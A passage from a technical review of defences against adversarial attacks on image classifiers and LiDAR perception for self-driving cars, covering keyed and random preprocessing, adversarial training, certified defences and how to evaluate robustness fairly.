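The number of possible keys also provides limited protection. An attacker with the denoiser's weights could scramble a noisy image with each key and look for the one that lets the denoiser clean the image best. At 1,000 keys a second, trying all 47 million would take about 13 hours. The paper argues that the weights don't easily reveal the key, because the denoiser never learns to unscramble anything, but it did not test this kind of search. For larger images, trying every key would take far too long, although an attacker might find a way to recover the key piece by piece.

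For a secret key to help, different keys must also make the system behave differently. *Adversarial Defense via Image Denoising with Chaotic Encryption* tested a later keyed defence by Taran and others, which averages the results of several differently keyed classifiers. Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 50% with three classifiers and 39% with 15. The paper attributes this to the defence's encryption, which hardly changes an image's appearance, so the attacker's own classifiers end up similar to the defender's.

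### Where the key has to be

*Adversarial Defense via Image Denoising with Chaotic Encryption* assumes that an attacker can read the model because it is in the car's memory, but a keyed defence has to keep its key in the same car. A short key is easier to protect than millions of weights, and a manufacturer could put it in a protected chip. However, the scrambled image would then leave the chip on its way to the denoiser, and anyone who could read it there and knew the original image could work out where each pixel had moved. So the denoiser would probably have to run in the protected area too.

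Changing the key requires training a new denoiser, though the classifier can stay the same. A manufacturer could distribute the new denoiser in a software update. *The Taboo Trap* (2018), which uses a key to choose how a detector monitors a network's internal values, presents changing the key as the defence against a white-box attacker.

Giving each device its own key can also limit how far one attack spreads. *Sitatapatra* (2019) builds a key into the network. It acknowledges that someone with access to a protected device can construct adversarial examples by observing its inputs and outputs, but those examples should not work on a device with a different key. The paper considers individual keys impractical for mass-market products that cost a few dollars. A carmaker could afford more, but with the denoising defence it would have to train and test one network for every key.

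### An optical layer nobody can read

A manufacturer can also build the secret into a physical object. Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, replaced one layer of an image classifier with an optical co-processor. This layer comes after the convolutional layers, which extract visual features, so the defence is part of the network even though it is hardware.

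The co-processor turns its input into a pattern of ones and zeros, sends light carrying this pattern through a material that scatters it, and measures the brightness at many points. The operation is

m = |Ux|²

where x is the binary input, m is the measured brightness and U is a very large matrix of random complex numbers. The scattering material determines U. Nobody chose its entries or stored them anywhere, so an attacker who takes over the computer can't read them from memory.

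The entries of U can still be measured. Brightness is the square of a light wave's size, so it doesn't show the wave's phase, which for real numbers is the sign. Suppose one row of U is (3, −2). The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give brightnesses of 9 and 4, so the entries have sizes 3 and 2. The input (1, 1) gives 1, so the signs must be opposite, because two entries with the same sign would have given 25. Phase retrieval recovers large matrices in the same way, from measurements with noise and limited precision.

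For a matrix with 10,000 inputs and 100,000 outputs, Cappelli and colleagues report that the fastest known method takes 72 minutes to recover the entries with a relative error of 32%, or 19 hours for an error of 8%. A defender can also change the matrix, for example by changing the wavelength of the light, and then retrain only the classifier's final part. If the defender did this often enough, an attacker might never have time to recover the matrix.

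However, the white-box experiments used a matrix with 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs, which has less than 0.5% as many entries. If the stated scaling holds at that size, recovering the matrix would take about 12 seconds for an error of 32% and just over three minutes for 8%. The quoted times therefore apply to a much better protected device than the one in the experiments.

### Robustness or gradient masking?

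The unknown matrix prevents ordinary backpropagation. To train the layers before it, Cappelli and colleagues used direct feedback alignment, which sends back a random mixture of the final error in place of the true gradient. Their attackers either computed gradients the same way or used BPDA with a different random matrix in place of U. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the defended network was 20 to 40 points more accurate under attack than the undefended one. BPDA did no better than the attack using direct feedback alignment.

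This is weak evidence of robustness because BPDA needs a stand-in that behaves like the real step, and an unrelated random matrix doesn't. The researchers call the setting white-box, but their attacker is gray-box and knows everything except the matrix U. Under the NIST definition, a white-box attacker would also know U, because it is a fixed part of the system.

Attacks that needed no gradient still found adversarial inputs. With up to 15,000 queries, the strongest of these attacks succeeded on 70% of CIFAR-10 images and 76% of CIFAR-100 images that the classifier defended by the optical layer had originally classified correctly. It succeeded on all such images when the classifier had no defence.

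Cappelli and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of their defence in turn to find out what caused this resistance. Turning the input into ones and zeros lowered the success rate of the strongest query attack by 20 points. The random matrix did almost nothing on its own, but the two together lowered the rate by 40 points. The researchers suggest that the binary step makes the classifier's responses harder to search. This may be a form of masking, because all their query attacks relied on the classifier's scores. An attack that uses only the final label would help test this.

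The resistance to transfer attacks came entirely from the unusual training method, not from the optical layer. A network trained from the start with both was less robust than one trained with the method alone.

Neither of these ablations tested the white-box claim. Cappelli, Launay and colleagues (2021) tested it in a follow-up, *ROPUST*, which added the optical layer to networks already trained to resist attacks. Accuracy under attack fell sharply when they simulated the layer and gave the attacker its matrix. It also fell sharply when they replaced the training method. A large part of the white-box result therefore came from the attacker's ignorance of the matrix, which is gradient masking. *ROPUST* also acknowledges that hiding parameters alone is less effective than adversarial training.

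The follow-up then simulated an attacker who had recovered part of the matrix. The approximation was

U′ = αU ⊙ M + (1 − α)R

- M selects the columns that the attacker has recovered.
- ⊙ means that the attacker keeps only those columns of U.
- α is the precision of the recovered columns, from 0 to 1.
- R is an unrelated random matrix.

The attack quickly became much more effective once the attacker's knowledge of the hidden hardware parameters passed a certain level. The best available retrieval methods did not reach that level, and against an attacker using them, the defended network was still more robust than the original. Hiding hardware parameters can therefore be useful, but a better measuring technique could suddenly make it much less effective.

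*ROPUST* also gives a reason not to credit the hardware with every improvement. The defended network resisted Square Attack, the random-search method, better than the original did, but replacing the optical layer with an ordinary one and retraining it on unaltered images gave the same improvement. The researchers could not explain why.

### Random defences without EOT

Many preprocessing defences use a fresh random value each time, so an attacker can't work on it over time as they could with a fixed secret. Evaluators had usually assumed that only expectation over transformation (EOT) could defeat these defences. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) tested that assumption by repeating earlier attacks without EOT.

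In the first experiment, the defence rotated each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. On 1,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 8/255, ten PGD steps with five random rotations per step caused an error every time. So did 50 steps with one rotation per step, which needed the same number of gradients. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong label, both attacks succeeded 99% of the time.

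They then repeated published attacks on five defences. Each defence had its own settings, so the success rates in the table can be compared only within a row.

| Defence | Gradients per image with EOT | Success with EOT | Gradients per image without EOT | Success without EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying 30 random crops and taking a vote | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
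| Switching off random neurons | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Keeping only the largest values in a layer | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Detecting images that respond unusually to noise | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

The defence that keeps only the largest values isn't random. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* includes it, according to the supplement, because the earlier attack had averaged gradients over many random changes to the image. The detector uses random noise to test an image, but doesn't pass a randomly altered image to the classifier.

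PGD can succeed without EOT because its successive steps partly average out the randomness. In the earlier example, the gradient for one pixel was 0.6, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in four random draws. An attacker who took one small step after each draw would brighten the pixel three times and darken it once, so it would end up brighter, as it would with EOT. This works best with many small steps, because each misleading draw then changes the pixel only slightly.

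EOT did help when the defence was more random. Gao and colleagues added strong noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5, to images whose pixels ran from 0 to 1. An attacker aiming for a particular label succeeded 40.3% of the time using 100 steps with ten draws per step, compared with 34.8% using 1,000 steps with one draw per step.

These results show that an earlier attack's use of EOT is no evidence that the defence would stop a simpler attack, but they aren't a reason to leave EOT out of a test.

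### Robustness and invariance

A designer could respond by adding more randomness, but the network must then give the right answer whatever the random values are. Designers usually achieve this by retraining the network on randomly altered images. A network that gives the same answer with and without the random step is invariant to that step. Gao and colleagues argue that this invariance undermines the defence, because a random step that no longer changes any answers can't change the answers to adversarial inputs either.

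They illustrate the argument with a classifier that receives a single number x. The two classes, A and B, are equally common. In each class, x is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and its mean is −1 in class A and +1 in class B. The classifier chooses B when x is positive. The attacker may move x by up to 0.5.

Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Without a defence, the classifier is right for Φ(1) = 84.1% of inputs. An input is still classified correctly after the attack only if it is more than 0.5 from the boundary on the correct side, which is true of Φ(0.5) = 69.1% of all inputs. The robust accuracy over inputs classified correctly before the attack is therefore 69.1/84.1 = 82.2%.

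The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The sum is now centred on 0 for class A and 2 for class B, with a variance of 2. If the boundary stays at zero, the two accuracies over all inputs are:

- clean accuracy: ½[Φ(0) + Φ(2/√2)] = 71.1%
- robust accuracy: ½[Φ(−0.5/√2) + Φ(1.5/√2)] = 60.9%

Retraining moves the boundary to 1, halfway between the new centres. Clean accuracy becomes Φ(1/√2) = 76.0%, and robust accuracy over all inputs becomes Φ(0.5/√2) = 63.8%. The system can also classify each input many times with different random numbers and take a majority vote. With enough draws, the vote always agrees with the original undefended classifier. For example, if an input from class B has x = 0.3, the retrained classifier is right in 62% of draws, so the vote is correct. If the attacker moves the input to −0.2, only 42% of draws are correct and the vote is wrong.

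| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy over all inputs | Robust accuracy over inputs correct before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| With random noise | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Retrained for the noise | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, with a majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as in the last column, which leaves out inputs where the noise causes errors before the attack begins. Noise seems to help on this measure, but it makes the system worse over all inputs. This supports their own view that the apparent robustness results from errors that the defence introduces.

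They also prove a theorem for this model. As the boundary moves towards its best position and the system then adds a majority vote, the defended classifier agrees more often with the undefended one, and robust accuracy over initially correct inputs strictly falls. The proof assumes a budget of 1 and a noise variance of 1, which make robust accuracy over all inputs exactly 50% at every stage. The fall therefore comes entirely from the growing number of inputs classified correctly before the attack. The theorem shows that measuring robust accuracy only over initially correct inputs is misleading, but on its own it doesn't show that randomness is useless for image classifiers.

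The image experiments test the idea more directly. The full version of BaRT, a defence that combines many random alterations, uses 25 kinds. Gao and colleagues tested up to six of them on ten ImageNet classes. Retraining raised accuracy on clean images above 90%, but the attacks then succeeded almost every time.

They also added random noise to CIFAR-10 images and attacked networks before and after retraining. Each attack targeted one chosen label, using 100 PGD steps, 20 draws per step and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

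| Standard deviation of the noise | Clean accuracy before and after retraining | Attack success before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% → 83.6% | 52.1% → 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% → 77.9% | 1.1% → 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% → 71.1% | 0.0% → 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% → 56.7% | 0.0% → 12.3% |

Attacks became more successful after retraining at every noise level, as the trade-off predicts. But with the strongest noise, the original network was about as accurate as guessing among ten classes, so the attacker's failure to make it output a chosen label is little evidence of robustness. Among the retrained networks, those with stronger noise were harder to attack and were still useful classifiers. Training with noise may therefore leave some real robustness, though with considerably lower clean accuracy. The researchers make an exception for randomised smoothing, which uses noise to certify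 a decision.

The supplement to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* applies the argument to the diffusion purifier DiffPure. A purifier that perfectly removed the noise it had added would leave the classifier as vulnerable as before. The supplement questions whether DiffPure's evaluation, with 100 PGD steps and 20 to 30 draws, was strong enough. The researchers couldn't check this because attacking eight small images took several hours. Du and colleagues later used the exact gradient and measured much lower robust accuracy, which supports the suspicion. That accuracy is still far above zero, so the model of perfect noise removal doesn't fully describe a real purifier.

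### Why randomness can do more in an active sensor

In the one-number model, the attacker doesn't need to know the random value, because moving a class B input down by 0.5 is the best choice for every draw. Image classifiers are more complicated, but an attacker can often find one change that works for most draws. Retraining the network to ignore the randomness tends to make such a change easier to find.

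An active sensor such as a LiDAR can randomize the signal it emits. With pulse fingerprinting, each shot consists of two pulses separated by a random interval, and the LiDAR accepts an echo only if its interval matches. If the interval is equally likely to be anywhere in a 100-nanosecond range and the receiver tolerates an error of 1 nanosecond either way, a forged pair sent in advance has at most a 2% chance of being accepted. The attacker can measure the right interval only after the LiDAR has emitted both pulses, and the next shot will use a new one.

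A real echo has the correct interval because it is a reflection of the LiDAR's own pulses, so the receiver can reject wrong intervals without becoming less accurate on real objects. In a software defence, ordinary and adversarial images go through the same random step, and the network has to tolerate that step for both. Gao and colleagues recommend that future defences find randomness that disrupts only adversarial inputs. Pulse fingerprinting comes close to this, although their paper is about software.

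The advantage of randomness disappears if the attacker can send one signal that works for many random values, as rapid pulse trains did against both random firing times and commercial fingerprints. It also disappears if the attacker can wait to observe the value and still send a useful copy.

Most cameras send out no signal that could carry a random value. If a camera varies its exposure at random, the variation affects a sticker and a genuine road sign alike, much as random changes in software would. Timed light pulses may be an exception. Domeke and colleagues' attack on HDR cameras depends partly on timing, so unpredictable exposure times might make it less reliable.

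### Exceptions in software

Randomness can also help defend software when the attacker has to learn from noisy outputs. *Output Randomization* (Park, Khan and colleagues, 2021) adds fresh noise to the scores that a classifier returns. In its tests, the attacker knows about the defence and the type of noise but not the values drawn, which is the right assumption for a fair test. The defence reduced the success rate of a score-based attack called ZOO to 0%.

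ZOO estimates the slope for each pixel from a pair of queries:

slope ≈ [L(x + h) − L(x − h)] / 2h

where h is the size of the change and L is the attacker's loss. Park and colleagues kept h at 0.0001. As a simplified example, suppose each measured loss contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The estimated slope then has a random error of about 71, which would hide a true slope of 0.5. The attacker would need to average about 20,000 pairs of queries just to reduce the error to the size of the slope.

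With h = 0.01, however, the error would be about 0.7, and two pairs would be enough. A larger change gives a less accurate slope estimate if the loss curves sharply, but an attacker who knows about the noise would try it. They could also use an attack that needs only the final label, which small amounts of noise rarely change. The ZOO result therefore applies only to an attack poorly suited to the defence.

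Gao and colleagues, in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, also accept that randomness can hinder a black-box attacker with few queries. They found no evidence that random preprocessing works against a white-box attacker, apart from the certificates that randomised smoothing provides. An outsider may be able to identify the random steps and average over them on their own computer, unless the defender keeps changing the set of possible steps.

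They see more promise in dividing a task into parts that an attacker has to defeat separately. For example, a system that listens for a spoken keyword could examine different frequency bands and choose among them at random. This works only if each band contains enough information to recognise the word, and if a change that fools the system in one band doesn't also fool it in the others. The face recognition detector that Xie and colleagues tested similarly uses randomly placed patches. The randomness helped even after the model had leaked, but more than half the hat attacks still succeeded.

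## Defences in the network

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence inside the network. Engineers attack the network throughout its training and teach it to give the right answer anyway. The defence doesn't rely on secret keys, which can leak, or on random values, which attackers can often average over. It can still work when the attacker has the finished weights, because it doesn't depend on hiding them.

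### Adversarial training

Ordinary training searches for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training images low. Mądry and colleagues set a harder target, a low average loss after an attacker has altered every image as harmfully as the budget allows:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- x is a training image, and y is its correct label.
- δ is the attacker's change, and ε is the budget.
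- L is the loss, and E is the average over the training data.

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the defender's. One training step works on both:

1. The training program takes a small batch of images, for example 128.
2. It runs PGD on the network as it currently stands, which gives an altered version of each image.
3. It computes the average loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
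4. It computes the gradient of this loss with respect to θ and moves θ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Training on each batch changes the network slightly, so the program has to compute new attacks for the next batch. If it reused a fixed set of attacked images, the network could learn to handle those and remain vulnerable to others.

*Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trained its networks with ten PGD steps of 0.007 and a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. Ten steps can move a pixel by 0.07, enough to cross the permitted range of 0.063. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass, so this training takes about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training.

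### AutoAttack and RobustBench

PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so adversarial training does not guarantee robustness to attacks that search better. Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into a test suite called AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. AutoAttack needs no tuning by the evaluator, who might choose poor settings.

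Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the usual loss. The other uses a loss that stays the same when the network multiplies all its scores by a constant. This helps because the usual loss can be so close to zero for a very confident network that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, a form of gradient masking. If the three highest scores are 1,000, 400 and 200, with the correct class first, the second loss depends on (1,000 − 400)/(1,000 − 200) = 0.75. Scores of 10, 4 and 2 give the same value.

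The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients and is limited to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 40 out of 100 images, with 25 images in common. Either attack alone would give a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they succeed on 55 images, which lowers it to 45%.

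*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) uses AutoAttack to rank published networks. The table gives the best results in its collection of downloadable models in May 2026. Both accuracies are calculated over all test images.

| Images | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
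| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the same collection has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero.

Mądry and colleagues' network has a robust accuracy of 44% on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, close to the 46% in their own evaluation. The robust accuracy of several preprocessing defences from the same period fell to zero when attackers adapted to them. The network with 73.71% robust accuracy dates from 2024, and its developers trained it on 300 million extra synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June 2026, so progress on this test has been slow for about two years.

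AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest figure anyone has found. The network in second place adds one operation to the first-place network. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but 73.10% under an attack using BPDA. Another network fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators attacked it with images computed on the network it was based on.

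Croce and colleagues limit their leaderboard to defences with a usable gradient, no randomness and no optimisation loop at run time because, they say, other defences often only obstruct gradient attacks. Rounding filters and diffusion purifiers are therefore excluded, and their published figures are not directly comparable with those in the table.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. An invented example gives one reason. Suppose a picture has one bold feature, worth +1 or −1, that indicates the right class 90% of the time, and thousands of faint features that average +0.02 for one class and −0.02 for the other. Together the faint features identify the class almost perfectly, so ordinary training relies on them.

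An attacker with a budget of 0.03 can move the faint features' average from +0.02 to −0.01, which reverses what they indicate. The same budget moves the bold feature only from 1 to 0.97. A network that has to withstand this attacker must rely on the bold feature, which gives 90% accuracy.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench with undefended ones. The average loss in clean accuracy relative to undefended networks of the same or a similar design was 3.5 percentage points for CIFAR-10 with the L2 budget, 7.6 for CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity budget, 8.5 for ImageNet and 17.5 for CIFAR-100. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because Bunzel had no figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss is 14.0 points, but only ten networks had such a match.

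ResNet-50 on ImageNet shows what a designer gets in return. In Croce and colleagues' collection, the ordinary version has a clean accuracy of 76.5% and a robust accuracy of zero. The most robust of three adversarially trained versions has 64.0% and 35.0%. If attackers alter a share q of all inputs, the overall accuracies are:

- ordinary network: 76.5 × (1 − q)
- adversarially trained network: 64.0 × (1 − q) + 35.0 × q

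The two are equal when q is about 26%, so if every error is equally bad, the defence is worthwhile only when attackers alter more than about a quarter of the inputs. An attacker would choose the moments when an error does most harm, which strengthens the case for the defence, but the defence causes extra errors on every ordinary drive.

Adversarial training may make a network less accurate in bad weather. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under heavy simulated fog, while three adversarially trained networks correctly classified only 22.0% to 38.8%. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image corruption, but a carmaker would need to check how it performs in the conditions its cameras face.

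### Training the preprocessor too

Zhou and colleagues found that putting a denoising filter in front of an adversarially trained network, which a designer might do to raise robust accuracy, can make the system much weaker. They tested three existing denoisers, APE-G, HGD and NRP, on CIFAR-10 with 40 PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. The attacker had full access to the denoiser and the network.

| Denoiser in front of the network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy over all images |
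|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 43.3% |
| APE-G | 82.5% | 27.4% |
| HGD | 82.6% | 7.9% |
| NRP | 82.4% | 13.7% |
| JATP, trained with attacks on the whole system | 83.7% | 41.7% |
| JATP′, which first learned together with another network | 82.5% | 43.9% |

A denoiser is itself a network, and an attacker can use it to amplify a change to an image. In one test, the sum of the absolute differences between an attacked image and its original averaged 7.51 before denoising and 18.68 after.

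The older denoisers had learned from attacks on the classifier alone, so their training examples never changed in response to the denoiser. Zhou and colleagues' joint adversarial training, JATP, computes each attack through both parts. In a simplified form, the problem is

min_φ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f(t_φ(x + δ)), y) ]

where t_φ is the denoiser, φ stands for its parameters and f is the classifier. The full method has the attacker disturb the classifier's internal features instead of the final loss, and adds a term that keeps the cleaned image close to the original. It updates only φ and leaves the classifier unchanged.

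For JATP′, Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier and a denoiser together, then put the denoiser in front of other classifiers. The last row of the table therefore shows how the denoiser performs with classifiers it wasn't trained with. A pair trained together might do better.

Even the best denoiser raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points, so nearly all the robustness came from the classifier. Joint training is more useful when a pipeline needs preprocessing anyway. A car's camera, for example, needs an ISP, and training the network on attacks computed without the ISP may prepare it for the wrong changes.

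### Randomised smoothing

With a certificate, defenders do not have to guess how good the best attack is. Randomised smoothing provides one for classifiers, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved its standard guarantee in 2019. The system adds fresh random noise to each of many copies of an input, classifies them and returns the most common answer.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common class, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every change with an L2 norm below

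R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

- σ is the standard deviation of the noise.
- Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The proof works because a change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the shifted cloud still overlaps with the original one. A small shift can therefore alter only some of the votes. In the worst case for the defender, a flat boundary at right angles to the change separates class A from the runner-up. The probability of class A then falls to

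Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In the example, a change of 0.32 reduces the probability from 90% to 74%, and a change of 0.64 reduces it to 50%, where the runner-up draws level.

Knowing the weights, the noise level and the proof does not help an attacker find a harmful change within the radius, as long as the system draws new noise for each input. Random preprocessing without a vote and a bound does not provide this guarantee.

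The system can't measure p_A exactly, so it estimates a lower limit from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 copies get class A, the true probability is above about 0.87 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius shrinks from 0.64 to about 0.56. At 30 frames a second, doing this for every frame would take 30,000 network runs a second. The network must also learn to classify very noisy images, which usually lowers its accuracy on clean images.

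A radius of 0.64 is small for a large image. An attacker who changes all 150,000 or so values of a 224 by 224 colour image equally can change each by at most 0.64/√150,000, or about 0.0017, and stay within the radius. That is less than half a brightness step in an 8-bit image. Turning a single pixel from white to black exceeds the radius, so the certificate doesn't cover even the smallest sticker.

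### One certificate across two stages

A certificate also applies only at the point where the system adds the noise. Suppose the system adds it to the network's input x, after the ISP has multiplied all values by four in a dark scene. A change of 0.16 in the raw image then becomes 0.64 in x, so the certified radius for the raw image is a quarter of the radius for x. If a manufacturer doesn't know how much its ISP can amplify a change, it can't guarantee anything about the raw image.

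The proof, however, holds for any function that turns an input into a label. An engineer with access to the raw reading could add the noise to it and treat the ISP and the network as one function, f(t(·)). The certificate would then cover changes to the raw reading, but the ISP would have to process every noisy copy.

Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, also treats two stages as one function, in this case a denoiser and a classifier. An ordinary classifier does badly on images with strong noise, so smoothing normally requires retraining it. Denoised smoothing instead puts a trained denoiser in front of the unchanged classifier. The system adds noise to each copy of the image, removes most of it with the denoiser, classifies the result and counts the votes. This suits a company that uses another firm's classifier and can't retrain it.

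The denoiser is positioned in preprocessing, but the certificate depends on the denoiser, the classifier and the vote together. A diffusion purifier works in a similar way, but if the system classifies only one cleaned copy, it has no vote counts for calculating a certified radius.

### Masks against stickers

Because an L2 budget is a poor description of a sticker, stickers need a different certificate. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, provides one. It assumes that the attacker controls one patch up to a stated size, anywhere in the image. The designer chooses a set of masks such that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. The system then proceeds as follows:

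1. It classifies the image once with each mask in place and returns the answer if all the results agree.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose result differs from the majority and adds every mask in the set as a second one. If all these results match the dissenting result, it returns that.
3. If no dissenting result passes this test, it returns the majority's answer.

The certificate requires the network to classify the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Suppose this is true and the attacker adds a patch. Some mask M covers the patch completely, so the masked image is the same as the clean image with M in place, and the network classifies it correctly. If all the first-round results agree, they must therefore be correct.

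If another mask gives a wrong result, adding M as the second mask hides the patch and restores the right answer, so the wrong result fails the test in step 2. If M is in the minority, all its second-round results are correct and the system returns the right answer. This argument holds even if the attacker knows the masks and the weights.

With 36 masks, an ordinary image takes 36 network runs, and checking the certificate takes 666 (36 single masks and 630 pairs). The check needs a clean image with a known label, so engineers can measure what share of their test images is certified but can't certify a new frame on the road. Randomised smoothing, by contrast, can calculate a radius for each input it receives.

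PatchCleanser also combines preprocessing with a defence in the network. It masks parts of the image before classification, then decides by comparing the network's predictions. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker uses two stickers in different places or a patch larger than the designer assumed. A mask large enough to cover a sticker on a nearby sign may also hide a distant sign completely, in which case the network can't classify the sign and the image gets no certificate.

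### A software answer to forged LiDAR echoes

An attacker who adds false points to a LiDAR scan fits neither the L2-budget model nor the patch model. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) looked for a physical regularity that such points violate. They assumed that a carmaker could change the software but not the sensor.

A real car five to eight metres ahead produces about 2,000 LiDAR points, yet 60 forged points could make driving software report a car. Sun and colleagues suspected that the detection networks had learned to recognise cars from few points, because distant or partly hidden cars produce few. To test this, they moved the points of 100 partly hidden cars to an open space just in front of the LiDAR. All three networks they tested still detected every car, and the confidence scores hardly changed. The same happened with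 100 distant cars.

A car at close range cannot return only a few LiDAR points unless something in front of it blocks the laser. The car itself also blocks the laser, so the LiDAR should receive almost no echoes from behind it. Sun and colleagues exploited the network's failure to check these rules in an attack that needs no knowledge of the network. With up to 200 forged points, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on average. They tested it mostly by inserting points into recorded road scenes.

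Their first defence, CARLO, checks each car that the network reports. A quick test looks at all the laser beams that point towards the reported car and calculates

g = points behind the car / (points in front of it + points inside it + points behind it)

As an invented example, a real car might have 40 points in front, 2,000 inside and 60 behind, so g, the share of points behind it, is about 3%. For a forged car with 40 points in front, 60 inside and 2,000 behind, g is about 95%. When g is inconclusive, a slower test estimates how much of the supposed car's volume the beams passed through. The two tests take about 8.5 milliseconds per car on average.

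CARLO reduced the average attack success rate from about 80% to 5.5%. At most 0.5% of the cars it rejected were real, and all of these were at least 40 metres away.

The second defence, sequential view fusion (SVF), changes the network. A first network processes the scan as seen from the LiDAR's position, where a car and whatever hides it appear next to each other. It estimates the probability that each point belongs to a vehicle, and the main network receives these probabilities along with the points. After retraining, the average attack success rate was 2.3%.

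In ordinary use, detection is less accurate with SVF than with CARLO. On moderately difficult cars, SVF lowered a standard detection score from 76.9% to 74.1% for one network and from 78.6% to 76.6% for another. CARLO raised the first network's score to 78.6% because it also removed some of that network's own false detections, and it left the second network's score unchanged.

Sun and colleagues also tried a form of adversarial training, adding forged cars to the training scans. The attack's success rate fell only from 83.6% to 70.1% on one network and from 88.3% to 79.7% on the other. Detection of the most difficult real cars worsened by more than 10%. The networks evidently learned little from the added examples about which objects can hide others.

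Both defences held up in Sun and colleagues' own adaptive tests. Against CARLO, the attacker tried to make the network report a smaller car, which would contain less empty space. Against SVF, the attacker tried to raise the probabilities from the first network, but none of the forged cars averaged above 0.2, compared with about 0.73 for real ones. But in both tests the attacker could only rotate and move a whole group of points. An attacker who could place each point separately would have many more options.

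The limit of 200 points is out of date, because Sato and colleagues later placed more than 6,000 points in chosen patterns on the same model of LiDAR. With enough forged points, an attacker could give the false car a dense surface and leave few echoes behind it, which would remove the evidence CARLO relies on. CARLO also checks only the cars the network reports, so it has nothing to examine when an attacker removes a real car from the scan.

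## What makes a robustness evaluation meaningful

Sun and colleagues' results depend on the restrictions they placed on their adaptive attacker as well as on their LiDAR defences. The same is true of every robustness figure, because an evaluator who chooses a weak enough attacker can make almost any defence look good. Many researchers therefore ask for an adaptive white-box test. The argument for it has three premises:

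1. The designer fixes the defence before the attacker chooses an attack.
2. Attackers eventually learn how the defence works.
3. A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if the attack was strong.

If all three premises are true, an evaluator who hides the defence from the test attacker gives the defence an easier test than real use will. Each premise is open to a reasonable objection.

### Can the defender respond later?

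Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is completely specified, and that is limited only by the threat model. Attacks on a car or a camera also normally come after the designer has specified the defence.

Even if a manufacturer changes its defence through software updates, an attacker can adapt between them. If an attacker needs two weeks to adapt to a new version and the manufacturer releases one every 13 weeks, the attack works for 11 weeks out of 13. Weekly updates would keep the manufacturer ahead of this attacker, but only if each update changed something that the attack depends on.

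Athalye and colleagues argue that a changed defence needs a new adaptive attack. They compare the final attack in an evaluation to scoring a model on its test data. Engineers who keep adjusting a defence until one fixed attack fails have fitted the defence to that attack. A manufacturer that relies on frequent updates should test whether the updates stop attacks by letting the attacker study one version and then running the attack on the next.

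### Do attackers learn the design?

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The exception is a freshly generated random value, such as the interval between a LiDAR's pulses, which the evaluator should withhold from the attacker.

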